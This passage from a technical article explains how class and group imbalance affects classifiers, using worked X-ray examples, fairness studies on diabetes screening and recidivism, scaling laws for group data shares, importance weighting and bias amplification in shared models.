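For a patient with x = 0.5, the likelihood ratio is e^1 = 2.72. Training at 90:10 divides the odds by 9, giving 0.30, or a 23% probability of illness. The adjustment adds ln 9 to the difference between the two logits, which multiplies the odds by 9, returning them to 2.72, or a 73% probability. That probability is correct if half the population is ill, but far too high if 10% is.

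If the deployment frequencies are known and uneven, the correction should match them. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) gives the general form, which subtracts ln P_train(y) and then adds ln P_use(y). Suppose 30% of the patients in an outbreak are ill. The old threshold of 1.10 would give an overall accuracy of 82.6%, and the balanced threshold of 0 would give 84.1%. The threshold for this population is ½ · ln(70/30) = 0.42, which gives 86.1%.

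All of this assumes the model has learned the training probabilities correctly. Neural networks are often over- or underconfident, so Menon and colleagues multiply the log-frequency term by a factor that they tune on held-out data. *Prior2Posterior* estimates the prior from the model's predictions, since the prior implied by a limited model can differ from the class counts.

Resampling can also break the assumption. Undersampling by discarding eight out of nine healthy patients at random makes the data 50:50 without changing the distribution of x among healthy patients, so the formula can convert the resulting probabilities back. SMOTE, a common alternative, creates artificial rare-class examples by interpolating between real ones, which changes the distribution of x within that class. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that the formula corrects the probabilities after undersampling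 but not after SMOTE.

### A rare attribute can leave the boundary where it was

In the dataset with attribute imbalance, 10% of the images come from the portable scanner, and half the patients on each scanner are ill. If both scanners give the same values of x for the same kind of patient, the best threshold is 0 for each scanner and therefore 0 for any mixture of them. The classifier correctly classifies 84.1% of the patients on each scanner, whether portable images make up half the data or one image in a thousand.

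A formula from Martinez and colleagues shows why. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the best shared prediction under two standard losses (cross-entropy and the Brier score) is

prediction at x = Σ_g α_g · p(x | g) · P(y | x, g) / Σ_g α_g · p(x | g)

This is an average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by how much of the training data at x comes from each group. If P(y | x, g) is the same for every group, the average equals that shared value, whatever the weights. The attribute term in the previous section's decomposition equals 1 in this case for the same reason.

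Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) conclude in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* that if the attribute adds no information about the label once the features are known, and ERM finds the best predictor, then ERM serves the worst-off group as well as training aimed at that group would. Blum and Stangl (2019) note in *Recovering from Biased Data* that when one rule is best for both groups, data from one group is enough to learn it.

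The groups can still have different accuracies. If the portable scanner produced blurrier images, with means of −0.5 and +0.5 instead of −1 and +1, its best threshold would still be 0, but only 69.1% of its patients would fall on the correct side. Accuracy would then differ by 15 points between the scanners. Adding more portable images would not close this gap, because the classifier already uses the best threshold for them.

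### A hidden attribute that shifts the features

A group's share of the data matters when the groups need different thresholds and the model cannot distinguish between the groups. Suppose the portable scanner adds 1 to every reading. Its readings then average 0 for healthy patients and +2 for ill patients, so its best threshold is 1, while the fixed scanner's is still 0. The hospital did not record which scanner took each image, and the classifier's only input is x.

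With portable images at 10% of the data, the shared threshold is the point where ill and healthy patients are equally common in the mixture. Write φ for the standard normal density:

0.9 · φ(x − 1) + 0.1 · φ(x − 2) = 0.9 · φ(x + 1) + 0.1 · φ(x)

The solution is x = 0.08, very close to the fixed scanner's own threshold. Other shares give other compromises:

| Portable share in training | Shared threshold | Fixed: all patients | Portable: all patients | Portable: healthy | Portable: ill |
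|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 0.00 | 84.1% | 73.9% | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 10% | 0.08 | 84.1% | 75.2% | 53.1% | 97.3% |
| 25% | 0.22 | 83.6% | 77.4% | 58.6% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 69.1% | 93.3% |

(The last four columns give the percentage classified correctly.)

At a 10% share, nearly half of the healthy patients on the portable scanner get a false alarm. Increasing the share to 50% raises the portable group's accuracy by about 6 points and lowers the fixed group's by about 3. Both groups still fall short of the 84.1% accuracy that each could reach with its own threshold.

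Giving the model the scanner type as an input removes the need for a compromise threshold. If b is 1 for a portable image and 0 for a fixed one, the log odds of illness are 2x − 2b, so even a linear model can apply the right threshold to each group. Accuracy is then 84.1% in each group, whatever the groups' shares of the data.

The log-prior correction leaves the threshold at 0.08. Half the patients are ill, both overall and on each scanner, so the correction adds the same amount to both logits.

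The two imbalances also cause different errors. Making a class rare lowers its odds by the same factor at every x, so whenever the classes overlap, the classifier always finds a smaller proportion of that class's members (lower recall). The errors in a rare attribute group depend on how the group differs from the majority. If the portable scanner subtracted 1 instead of adding it, the table's last two columns would swap, and the classifier would miss nearly half of the ill patients on that scanner instead of raising false alarms about the healthy ones.

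A model may not need the scanner in a separate field if it can identify the scanner from the image. Singh and colleagues prove that if the features identify each group and the model can use a different rule for each, ERM performs as well on every group as that group's own best rule. If some group had a better rule, the model could lower the average loss by using it for that group alone, so the original model could not have minimised that loss. If the features identify only some members of a group, and no one else is misidentified as a member, the guarantee covers only those members. The guarantee also requires a flexible model, since a restricted one may have to compromise between groups even when the attribute is available.

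### Risk scores that leave out an attribute

Diabetes screening is a real example of the hidden shift. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, fitted risk models to survey data on 18,000 US adults, with and without race and ethnicity as inputs. They assumed that screening benefits a patient whose risk is above 1.5%. The model without race gave a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, which is below the screening threshold. But close to 2% of Asian patients with that score had diabetes. The same model gave a 40-year-old White patient with an index of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, but the actual rate among such patients was 1.3%.

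The model without race failed to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and recommended it for about 9% of White patients who could not. Including race removed these systematic errors. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that there may be good reasons to leave race out of medical decisions, such as guarding against biological determinism, but argue that doing so harms patients in every group. They did not vary the groups' shares, so their figures measure the effect of hiding the attribute and cannot show how its rarity would affect errors.

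In criminal justice, the error is in the opposite direction from the one in the diabetes study, where Asian patients miss out on a test. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, report that a woman is usually less likely than a man with a comparable criminal record to go on to commit a violent crime. A score that ignores sex can therefore overstate women's risk and lead to harsher decisions than their risk warrants. Some jurisdictions, such as Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men.

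### When one group's positives go missing

An attribute imbalance can also contain a class imbalance. Suppose the scanners produce identical readings and start with 5,000 patients each, half of them ill, but the archive loses eight out of nine ill patients from the portable scanner. Portable images fall to 36% of the data, which looks like a mild attribute imbalance, but healthy patients in the portable group now outnumber ill ones 9 to 1.

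If the scanner type is an input, the model applies a threshold of 1.10 to portable images and finds only 46% of the ill patients in that group, while it still finds 84.1% in the fixed group. If the scanner type is hidden, the pooled ratio is 5,000 healthy to 2,778 ill, the shared threshold is 0.29, and the model finds 76% of the ill patients on either scanner. Including the scanner type helped the portable group when its readings had shifted, but here it concentrates the loss in detection on that group, because the model learns a difference in illness rates that exists only in the archive.

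Blum and Stangl analyse the loss of positive examples from one group, assuming unlimited data. In their model, the best rule classifies the same fraction of groups A and B as positive, and each person's true label differs from the rule's answer with probability ε. The training data include all examples from group A and all negative examples from group B, but each positive example from group B is kept only with probability ρ.

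If ε = 1/3, then of 900 members of group B whom the best rule calls positive, 600 are positive and 300 are not. If ρ is also 1/3, only 200 of the positives survive, so the negatives outnumber them, and ERM does best on the surviving data by calling everyone in group B negative. In general, this happens when ρ is below ε / (1 − ε). If the best rule never errs, ε is 0 and losing positives does no harm, because no negatives are mixed in with those that remain. The switch is abrupt because everyone the best rule calls positive has the same chance of being positive. In the X-ray example, that chance varies with x, so the threshold moves gradually.

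If the survival rate is known, counting each surviving positive 1/ρ times restores the original proportions. Blum and Stangl infer ρ by comparing the groups, which works only if positives were equally common in both to begin with. They also study a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires the classifier to find the same fraction of positives in each group. Random loss does not change the fraction that the best rule finds, so that rule still satisfies the constraint on the damaged data. A classifier that called all of group B negative would have to do the same to group A, at a large cost in errors. With β_B as group B's share of the undamaged population, ERM under this constraint recovers the best rule if

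(1 − β_B)(1 − 2ε) + β_B · ((1 − ε)ρ − ε) > 0

This holds for every ρ if group B is less than half the population and ε is below 1/3. Demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions in both groups, fails even when ε is 0. If half of each group is positive and half of group B's positives are missing from the data, the best rule labels 1/2 of group A positive but only 1/3 of the remaining group B, so demographic parity rules it out.

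Real groups often differ in how common the positive label is. Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification*, drop the assumption of equal rates and estimate ρ from a small sample that has lost nobody. With p as the positive rate in that sample and p′ as the rate in the damaged data,

1/ρ = [p / (1 − p)] / [p′ / (1 − p′)]

For the portable scanner, the true odds of illness are 1 to 1 but the odds in the archive are 1 to 9, so each ill patient in the archive should count nine times. A patient can belong to several groups at once, as a Black woman does. The method estimates a rate for each group and multiplies the rates, so it doesn't need a separate estimate for every combination of groups. This requires group memberships to be independent.

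The experiment removed positives from income, employment and reoffending data at random rates for each group, and was repeated 100 times. On the income and employment data, reweighting came close to the accuracy of a model trained on undamaged data, while SMOTE and undersampling did worse. On the reoffending data, reweighting fell slightly short. The conditions favoured reweighting, because the positives were removed in the way it assumes and it had an undamaged sample, a fifth of the training data, which the two resampling methods did not have.

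## Error from having few examples of a group

A rare attribute can do harm when data is limited, because a classifier has to learn whatever is specific to a group from that group's own examples. With unlimited data, it does no harm as long as one rule suits every group. A rare class has the same problem as a rare attribute, since only X-rays of ill patients show what the disease looks like.

Suppose the hospital's software sets its threshold at the midpoint between the average readings of ill and healthy patients in its data. The true averages are +1 and −1, so the midpoint should be 0. With thousands of healthy patients but only ten ill ones, the average for the ill is typically off by 1/√10 = 0.32, which moves the midpoint by 0.16. The detection rate falls from 84.1% to 80.0% if the midpoint moves up by that amount, and rises to 87.7% if it moves down. With 1,000 ill patients, the detection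 rate typically changes by only 0.4 percentage points. Unlike the effect of the class prior, which always counts against the rare class, this error can go in either direction.

### Shared weights and separate baselines

Rolf and colleagues analyse a linear model in which two groups have almost everything in common. It predicts a number, such as a patient's lung capacity, from d features. Both groups share the same weights w on the features, but each has its own baseline c_g:

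y = w · x + c_g + noise

If v is the variance of the noise, the expected squared error on a new member of group g is approximately

v · (1 + 1/n_g + d/n)

The 1 is noise that nobody can predict. The 1/n_g comes from estimating the baseline, which only the group's own members reveal, and the d/n comes from estimating the shared weights, to which everyone contributes. With 100 women, 9,900 men and 50 features, the errors in multiples of v are:

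| | Noise | Own baseline | Shared weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 1.0150 |
| 9,900 men | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 1.0051 |

Estimating the baseline adds 99 times as much error for the women as for the men, but the women's total error is only 1% higher, because one extra number is easy to learn from 100 people. If the model also had to learn separate weights for the women on all 50 features, their error would be about 2.04, twice the noise, while the men's would stay close to 1.01. The extra error for a small group therefore depends on both its size and how much the model has to learn separately for it.

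When a group has few examples, giving the model a group attribute as an input can increase its error on that group. With unlimited data, knowing the scanner type could only help, but with few images from portable scanners, the model may learn the wrong correction for them. In experiments with census and online-course records, Rolf and colleagues found that the model's loss on a very small group generally got worse when the inputs included such attributes.

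A model with no group-specific part can spread estimation error evenly between a small group and a large one. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study two groups whose true weights differ but who must share one linear predictor, as US lending law is commonly understood to require. They compare the predictor estimated from a sample with the best shared predictor for a chosen balance between the groups. If the features are equally spread in both groups, and the designer already knows that spread, estimation adds the same expected error to each group because both use the same imperfect weights. This holds even when one group supplied 100 examples and the other 9,900.

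In any one sample, though, estimation error can affect the groups very differently. Fallah and colleagues show that the weighted average loss grows with the square of the error, while each group's own loss usually changes in direct proportion to it. A small error can therefore help one group and hurt the other while hardly changing the average. Similarly, a shift of 0.16 in the threshold example changes the detection rate by about 4 points but the average accuracy of the two classes by only 0.3.

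### A scaling law for each group

Few real models allow such exact algebra. Rolf and colleagues therefore propose an approximate law for how a group's loss falls as the dataset grows:

loss of group g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

The σ_g term is the part of the loss that only the group's own examples can reduce. The τ_g term shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whichever group the new examples come from. The constant δ_g is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, because of label noise or the model's limits. The exponents p and q determine how fast the first two terms shrink. With p = 1, doubling the group's examples halves the σ_g term, but with p = 0.5, halving it takes four times as many examples. The baseline model above fits this pattern with p = q = 1, σ_g² = v, τ_g² = d · v and δ_g = v.

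If a hospital trains a separate classifier for each sex, τ_g is 0, and adding men's X-rays does not improve the classifier for women. If sex is irrelevant to the task and the model treats it as irrelevant, σ_g is 0. One more X-ray of a man then helps women as much as one more X-ray of a woman, so each sex's share of the training data has no effect. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) gave an earlier law with no τ_g term, which left out any benefit from other groups' data.

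### The training shares that minimise average loss

Suppose a designer can afford n examples and may choose how many come from each group. Weighting each group's loss by its deployment share β_g gives the average loss in use:

Σ_g β_g · [σ_g² · (α_g · n)^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g]

The training shares α_g appear only in the σ_g terms, so the problem is to minimise Σ_g β_g · σ_g² · α_g^(−p) while the shares add up to 1. At the minimum, moving an example from one group to another must bring no gain, so the derivative p · β_g · σ_g² · α_g^(−(p+1)) has to be the same for every group. Solving for α_g gives

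α_g proportional to (β_g · σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

With p = 1 and equal σ_g, the best shares are proportional to the square roots of the deployment shares. For a minority that makes up 10% of the population, the ratio is √0.1 to √0.9, or 1 to 3, so its best training share is 25%. The table gives the σ_g terms for several choices, in multiples of σ²/n:

| Minority's training share | Minority | Majority | Average in use |
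|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100.0 | 1.01 | 10.91 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Over-sampling the minority can also reduce the average error. Raising its share of the training set from 10% to 25% cuts the minority's error term by 60% and raises the majority's by 20%, so the average falls by 20%. A training set with equal numbers from both groups has the same average error as one that matches the population's proportions, but no gap between the groups.

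The figure of 25% depends on p and σ_g. The minority's best training share is 19% with p = 0.5 and 14% with p = 0.2, because extra examples reduce a small group's loss more slowly when p is lower. With p = 1, its best training share falls below its population share only if its σ_g² is less than a ninth of the majority's. Rolf and colleagues prove that, when σ_g is equal across k groups, any group that makes up at most 1/k of the population should have at least its population share of the training data. Larger groups can also need more than their population share. If four groups make up 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population and p = 1, their best training shares are 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%, so the 30% group gains as well as the two smallest.

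Fallah and colleagues arrive at a different rule for their shared predictor. If the noise and the spread of the features are the same in both groups, and the designer knows that spread, the best training shares equal the groups' weights in the objective. A minority that counts for 10% should supply 10% of the data. The two rules differ because they minimise different sums:

separate baselines: β/n_1 + (1 − β)/n_2

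shared predictor: β²/n_1 + (1 − β)²/n_2

In the model with separate baselines, an error in the minority's baseline affects only the minority, which is a fraction β of the population. In the shared predictor, the minority's estimated weights are scaled by β, so their squared error is scaled by β². The case for over-sampling therefore depends on the model having something to learn about the minority in particular. That case returns if the designer must also estimate how the features are spread, because mistakes about the spread add an error that grows with the difference between the groups' true weights. Fallah and colleagues find that sampling should be more even when the groups are very different.

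### Experiments on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested the effect of training shares on images, text and tables:

| Dataset | Groups and population shares | Task | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | animals 10%, vehicles 90% | moves by air or by land | 10,000 |
| ISIC | aged 55 or over 43%, younger 57% | malignant or benign skin lesion | 4,092 |
| Goodreads | history 38%, fantasy 62% | rating that goes with a book review | 50,000 |
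| Mooc | secondary education or less 16%, more 84% | earned an online-course certificate | 3,897 |
| Adult | women 50%, men 50% | income above $50,000 | 10,771 |

The experiments kept the number of training examples fixed, varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, and trained ten models at each share. CIFAR-4 is the cleanest test because half the images in each group show something that flies, so changing the groups' shares does not change the class balance.

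On CIFAR-4, the average loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images. On ISIC, it rose sharply when older patients made up less than 20%. The other three datasets were less sensitive, though their best training sets still contained some of each group. Between the extremes, the average loss was nearly flat on all five datasets, but the losses of individual groups could change considerably. A designer therefore has some freedom to lower one group's loss without raising the average much.

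The ISIC result mixes an imbalance in age with an imbalance in class. Lesions were malignant in 31% of the older patients' images but only 8% of the younger patients'. A training set with equal numbers of images from older and younger patients has about 810 malignant images, and one with no older patients has about 340. Some of the rise in loss may therefore come from having fewer malignant images rather than fewer older patients.

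To fit the scaling law, Rolf and colleagues added runs in which the total size varied too, making 1,240 per dataset, and let the exponents differ between groups:

| Group | Exponent p for own-group data | Exponent q for everyone's data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4: animals | 0.47 | no effect found |
| CIFAR-4: vehicles | 0.54 | no effect found |
| ISIC: 55 or over | 0.20 | no effect found |
| ISIC: under 55 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
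| Goodreads: history | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Goodreads: fantasy | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Mooc: secondary or less | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Mooc: more than secondary | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Adult: women | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Adult: men | 0.21 | 0.50 |

On CIFAR-4, τ_g is close to 0. Pictures of birds and horses barely improved recognition of planes and cars, while doubling a group's own images cut its σ_g term by about 30%. On the text and tabular datasets, once each group had a minimum number of examples, the total amount of data mattered more than which group it came from. None of the fitted values of p is near 1, so the 25% in the worked example probably overstates how far a designer should over-sample.

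The individual fitted parameters are not very reliable. With an exponent of 0.02, doubling the number of women in Adult reduces the σ_g term by only about 1%, so the term is almost indistinguishable from the constant δ_g. The estimate of σ_g for fantasy reviews is also uncertain, at 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the values literally and note that they change with the smallest group size included in the fit. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, also found the fitted parameters unstable on chest X-rays, where some groups' accuracy hardly depended on their share of the training data.

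The law also assumes that more data never hurts. The wider ISIC archive includes a study called SONIC, which supplied 7,401 of 16,965 training images, all of them benign. When Rolf and colleagues left SONIC out, performance on the other studies improved from 0.890 to 0.905. (The measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one.)

### Planning a dataset from a pilot sample

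If the law held reliably, a designer could fit it to a small sample and use it to decide what else to collect. Rolf and colleagues simulated this on Goodreads. They fitted the law to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, then used it to choose each genre's share of a new training set of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews. This time they aimed to minimize the loss for whichever genre had the higher loss. They repeated the procedure with ten different pilot samples.

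On average, the chosen shares gave a lower worst-group loss than equal shares or population shares, without raising the average loss over all readers. But the recommendations varied widely. For a new set of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share of history ranged from 0.02% to 4%. For 40,000 reviews, eight times the size of the pilot, it ranged from 0.002% to 82%. A search over all shares in steps of one percentage point put the best value between 1% and 7%, depending on the size of the new set. History accounts for 38% of the reviews in use, but the worst-group objective gave nearly all the data to fantasy, evidently the harder genre. A designer with only one pilot sample could not tell whether its recommendation was good.

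### Why heavy weights are unreliable

When collecting more data is impossible, as it often is, the alternative is to give the existing examples of a small group more weight. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by β_g / α_g, where β_g is the group's share of the people the model will serve and α_g is its share of the training data. If women are 100 of 10,000 training examples but half of the people the model will serve, each woman counts 0.5/0.01 = 50 times and each man about 0.5 times. The weighted average is then an unbiased estimate of the model's average loss on the people it will serve.

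It is also a noisy estimate, because half of it depends on 100 people. One woman with a wrong label does as much damage as 99 such men. Write λ for the total weight on the women, n_1 for their number and n_0 for the number of men. If individual losses vary equally in both groups, the weighted data are as informative about the average loss as an unweighted sample of size

1 / (λ²/n_1 + (1 − λ)²/n_0)

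With λ = 0.5 this is 396. A dataset of 5,000 women and 5,000 men would estimate the same average with the precision of all 10,000 examples. Weighting changes what training minimises, as new data would, but it adds no information about women.

Rolf and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a fixed model. The most precise estimate of the model's loss on a given mixture of groups weights each example in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of the loss in its group, and sets each group's share of the sample so that the weighted data match the mixture. If the standard deviation is the same in every group, all examples should have equal weight and the sample should have the same group shares as the mixture. This result applies to measuring a loss, but training a model to reduce that loss can favour other shares, as in the 25% example.

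In their experiments, too, weights were only a partial substitute for data. Importance weighting and worst-group training helped most when one group was nearly absent from the training set. Even then, they helped less than a well-chosen training set did, and most of their advantage disappeared once the groups' shares were good. Importance weighting had little effect on the random forests for Mooc and Adult, and it increased the loss on Goodreads. Worst-group training, tested only on the two image datasets, reduced the groups' losses more than importance weighting did.

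### The best weight for a limited sample

The correct weight for infinite data is thus too large for a small sample. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, calculate how much too large. They again use two groups with different baselines, but the predictor has only one baseline and must compromise. Let α and β be the minority's training and deployment shares, and Δ the difference between the baselines. For large n, the expected loss is approximately

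v + Δ² · [β(1 − λ)² + (1 − β)λ²] + v · [λ²/α + (1 − λ)²/(1 − α)] · (d + 1)/n

The Δ² term is the cost of the compromise, and it is smallest when λ = β. The last term is the estimation error, which is smallest when λ = α, with no reweighting at all. The best weight lies between the two:

λ* = (β + η · α) / (1 + η), where η = v · (d + 1) / (n · Δ² · α · (1 − α))

In the earlier example of 100 women and 9,900 men, if β = 0.5, v = 1, Δ = 1 and there are 50 features, then η is 0.52 and λ* is 0.33. Each woman should therefore count 33 times instead of 50, which raises the equivalent sample size from 396 to about 865. With ten times as many people of each sex, λ* is 0.48, close to the full correction. If the baselines are equal, it is best not to reweight.

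Asiaee and Aryan extend the result to a broad family of models, including regularised logistic regression. They derive an upper bound on the loss with the same two parts, and the weight that minimises it is again a mixture of the training share and the deployment share. The bound contains constants that are unknown in practice, so they choose the mixture by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out parts of the training data. In a synthetic example with 2,000 training cases, a training share of 10% and a deployment share of 50%, the best weight was about 0.30. Its loss was 0.542, compared with 0.551 without weights and 0.556 with full weights, but these differences are small next to the variation between runs, about 0.04.

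The gains on real data were also small. In the Adult experiment, women made up 10% of the training data and half of the test data. The intermediate weight gave 83.1% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the intermediate weight gave 66.8% and ordinary training 65.2%, but full weighting reached 66.5%. The models used only five input features for Adult and two for COMPAS, which left little estimation error to remove.

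Asiaee and Aryan then made the shortage extreme, with 500 training records from Adult of which only 1%, or five, came from women:

| Weighting | Accuracy | Standard deviation over 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 0.6 |
| Full | 81.3% | 2.2 |
| Intermediate | 82.3% | 0.5 |

Five records hold little information about women, however they are weighted. Full weighting made the result depend heavily on which five women were in the sample. The intermediate weight avoided that but was barely better than ignoring the imbalance.

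Holstege and colleagues found larger gains in neural networks when they retrained only the last layer. They applied five existing correction methods to Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, first with each method's standard weights and then with weights tuned on held-out data. Tuning improved the intended measure in 12 of the 15 comparisons at the 10% significance level, by up to 5.6 points. Each group in these benchmarks is a combination of class and attribute, so the results do not isolate the effect of a rare attribute.

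Waterbirds, the smallest of the three datasets, benefited most. On CelebA, the benefit for importance weighting grew as the researchers discarded data and peaked when about a tenth was left. It shrank when only a twentieth was left, probably because the held-out set had become too small to tune the weights.

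## Unequal groups sharing one model: data geometry, model size and training time

Two groups that share a model can differ in more than size. One may be more varied, have a higher rate of disease, or follow a different rule, yet the model must fit both with a single set of weights. Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, built an artificial data model with a separate parameter for each of these differences, so they could change one while holding the others fixed.

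### The Teacher-Mixture model

Suppose each X-ray is a list of d numbers instead of one. In the Teacher-Mixture model, each group's inputs form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. Group A's cloud has its centre at u/√d and group B's at −u/√d, where u is the shift vector. The clouds have variances s_A² and s_B², and they overlap so much that the features only weakly indicate which group an example comes from. Each group g has its own linear labelling rule, called a teacher:

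y = sign(w_g · x / √d + b_g)

A single linear classifier, the student, learns from the pooled examples by ERM with a penalty on large weights. If w_A and w_B point in different directions, no linear student can classify everyone in both groups correctly, just as no single threshold worked for both scanners in the one-dimensional example.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues list six possible sources of bias:

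| Source | In the model | In an X-ray archive |
|---|---|---|
| Training share | α_A, the fraction of examples from group A | 10% of images come from the portable scanner |
| Group variance | s_g², the width of the cloud | patients on one scanner are more varied |
| Label frequencies | b_g, the rule's intercept | illness is more common on one scanner |
| Group-label correlation | m_g = w_g · u / d | images from one scanner look more like those of ill patients |
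| Similarity of the rules | the cosine between w_A and w_B | the same shadow can mean different things on each scanner |
| Dataset size | n/d, examples per feature | 500 images described by 1,000 numbers |

As n and d grow with their ratio fixed, random fluctuations average out, and a few equations give the student's accuracy on each group. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derived these equations with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and checked them against simulations. They measure bias as the accuracy on group A divided by the accuracy on group B, and treat a ratio below 80% as a large bias.

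### Bias when one rule fits both groups

If the two groups' rules differ and group A is scarce, the student mostly follows group B's rule, and the ratio can fall below 80%. The ratio can also fall below 80% when both groups have the same rule.

Whether unequal shares lead to unequal accuracy depends on where the groups' data clouds lie. If the shared rule is unrelated to the shift (m = 0) and the clouds are equally wide, the groups have equal accuracy whatever their shares of the data. A shortage of data then harms both groups alike, as it did in the shared predictor that Fallah and colleagues studied.

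If m is not 0, the groups have different label frequencies. With zero intercepts, the fraction of positive labels is Φ(m/s_A) in group A and Φ(−m/s_B) in group B. For m = 0.5 and variances of 0.5, these fractions are 76% and 24%. If group A makes up 10% of the data, 29% of all labels are positive. A student with too few examples to estimate the rule well can still reduce its loss by predicting "negative" more often, which is usually right for group B but wrong for group A.

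Sarao Mannelli and colleagues attribute this bias to overfitting to the larger group. They show that more data reduces it, since the student can learn the correct rule.

### A compact minority can do better than the majority

The groups' variances can matter more than their shares of the data. When both groups follow the same rule and each supplies half the data, the classifier is equally accurate on them only if their variances are equal. If the variances differ, accuracy can be higher on a group with 10% of the data than on the majority. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues explain that fewer examples are needed for a tightly concentrated group.

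However, part of this advantage may come from the labels. These calculations used m = 0.5, so narrowing a group's cloud also makes its labels more one-sided. Always predicting the group's more common label would be right 76% of the time at a variance of 0.5 and 94% of the time at 0.1. The result shows that equal shares do not guarantee equal accuracy, but it does not separate the benefit of compactness from the effect of one-sided labels.

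Sarao Mannelli and colleagues apply the result to drug trials, which have often left out women on the grounds that their responses are more variable. In their model, greater variability is a reason to recruit more women, possibly enough to make up more than half of the participants.

### Splitting the data by group

Training a separate classifier for each group is one possible response to these biases, but in the Teacher-Mixture model it tends to harm the smaller group. When group A made up 10% of the data and the two groups' rules were similar enough, a student trained on both groups was more accurate on group A than one trained only on group A's examples, unless the dataset was very small. The larger group also benefited from sharing at intermediate dataset sizes, but not once it had enough data of its own.

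A compromise is to train two linear classifiers together and add a penalty for the difference between them:

(γ/2) · |w_1 − w_2|²

Here w_1 and w_2 are the learned weights for the two groups. With γ = 0 the classifiers are independent, and a very large γ makes their weights almost identical. In the model, an intermediate γ narrowed the accuracy gap without harming the larger group. Preliminary tests on CelebA gave similar results.

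To check the effect of training shares on real data, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues converted 20,000 CelebA photographs to features with a pretrained network and trained a logistic regression to recognise wavy hair. They grouped people by whether they wore lipstick and gave both groups the same label frequencies. Making either group scarce raised its error relative to the other's. The same pattern appeared in a US survey of medical spending, with age as the attribute. In CelebA, the share at which the two groups had equal error varied with the label and was not always one half.

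### When a shared model amplifies a disparity

A gap between groups may exist before they share a model, because one group is harder to predict. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, separate that gap from the effect of sharing. Let R_g(f) be the expected error of model f on group g, f_A and f_B the models trained on each group alone, and f the model trained on both. Then

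expected disparity = |R_B(f_B) − R_A(f_A)|

observed disparity = |R_B(f) − R_A(f)|

amplification = observed disparity / expected disparity

For example, if separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14, the expected disparity is 0.04. If the shared model has errors of 0.11 and 0.19, the observed disparity is 0.08 and the amplification is 0.08/0.04 = 2. A ratio above 1 means that sharing has widened the gap. The ratio can fall below 1 even when both groups do worse than with separate models, as with shared errors of 0.20 and 0.21, which give a ratio of 0.25.

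Subramonian and colleagues calculate the ratio for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They first pass the features through a random projection, whose output size sets the number of parameters. This imitates a neural network with adjustable width and a linear activation function.

In their main analysis, the groups are equally large and have no spurious features, though their true weights differ. With almost no penalty and 10,000 training examples, 5,000 from each group, the pattern is roughly:

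| Parameters | Features | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| very few | any number | about 1 |
| about 5,000 | more than 5,000 | below 1 |
| about 10,000 | more than 10,000 | peaks above 1 |
| far more than 10,000 | more than 10,000 | stays above 1 |
| far more than 10,000 | about 10,000 | far above 1 |

The changes near 5,000 and 10,000 parameters occur partly because small amounts of noise can cause very large errors when a model is just large enough to fit every training example. This size is called the interpolation threshold. Each separate model has 5,000 examples and reaches the threshold at 5,000 parameters, which inflates the expected disparity and lowers the ratio. The shared model reaches it at 10,000 parameters, which inflates the observed disparity. The ratio therefore compares models that differ in how much data they have, as well as in whether the groups share a model.

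With 0.75 features per example, strong regularisation brought the ratio close to 1 at every model size. As regularisation weakened, the ratio generally rose above 1 in models with more parameters than examples and fell below 1 in smaller ones. Near one parameter per example, the ratio first fell and then rose. In this simplified setting, weaker regularisation corresponds roughly to longer training, so stopping early could sometimes avoid amplification.

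Subramonian and colleagues also found a case where sharing a model narrows the gap between groups. They coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and trained a convolutional network to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9. They mislabelled 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. As training went on, separate models for each colour developed a clear gap, while the shared model performed about equally well on both colours. It could apply what it learned from the cleaner red labels to the green digits.

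Making a model larger does not always remove a minority group's disadvantage. Subramonian and colleagues studied a case in which some features varied only within the minority, so majority examples carried no information about them. For some ratios of features to examples, the minority's error stayed above the majority's no matter how large the model was. The gap shrank as the proportion of features common to both groups increased.

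### Do larger models harm minorities?

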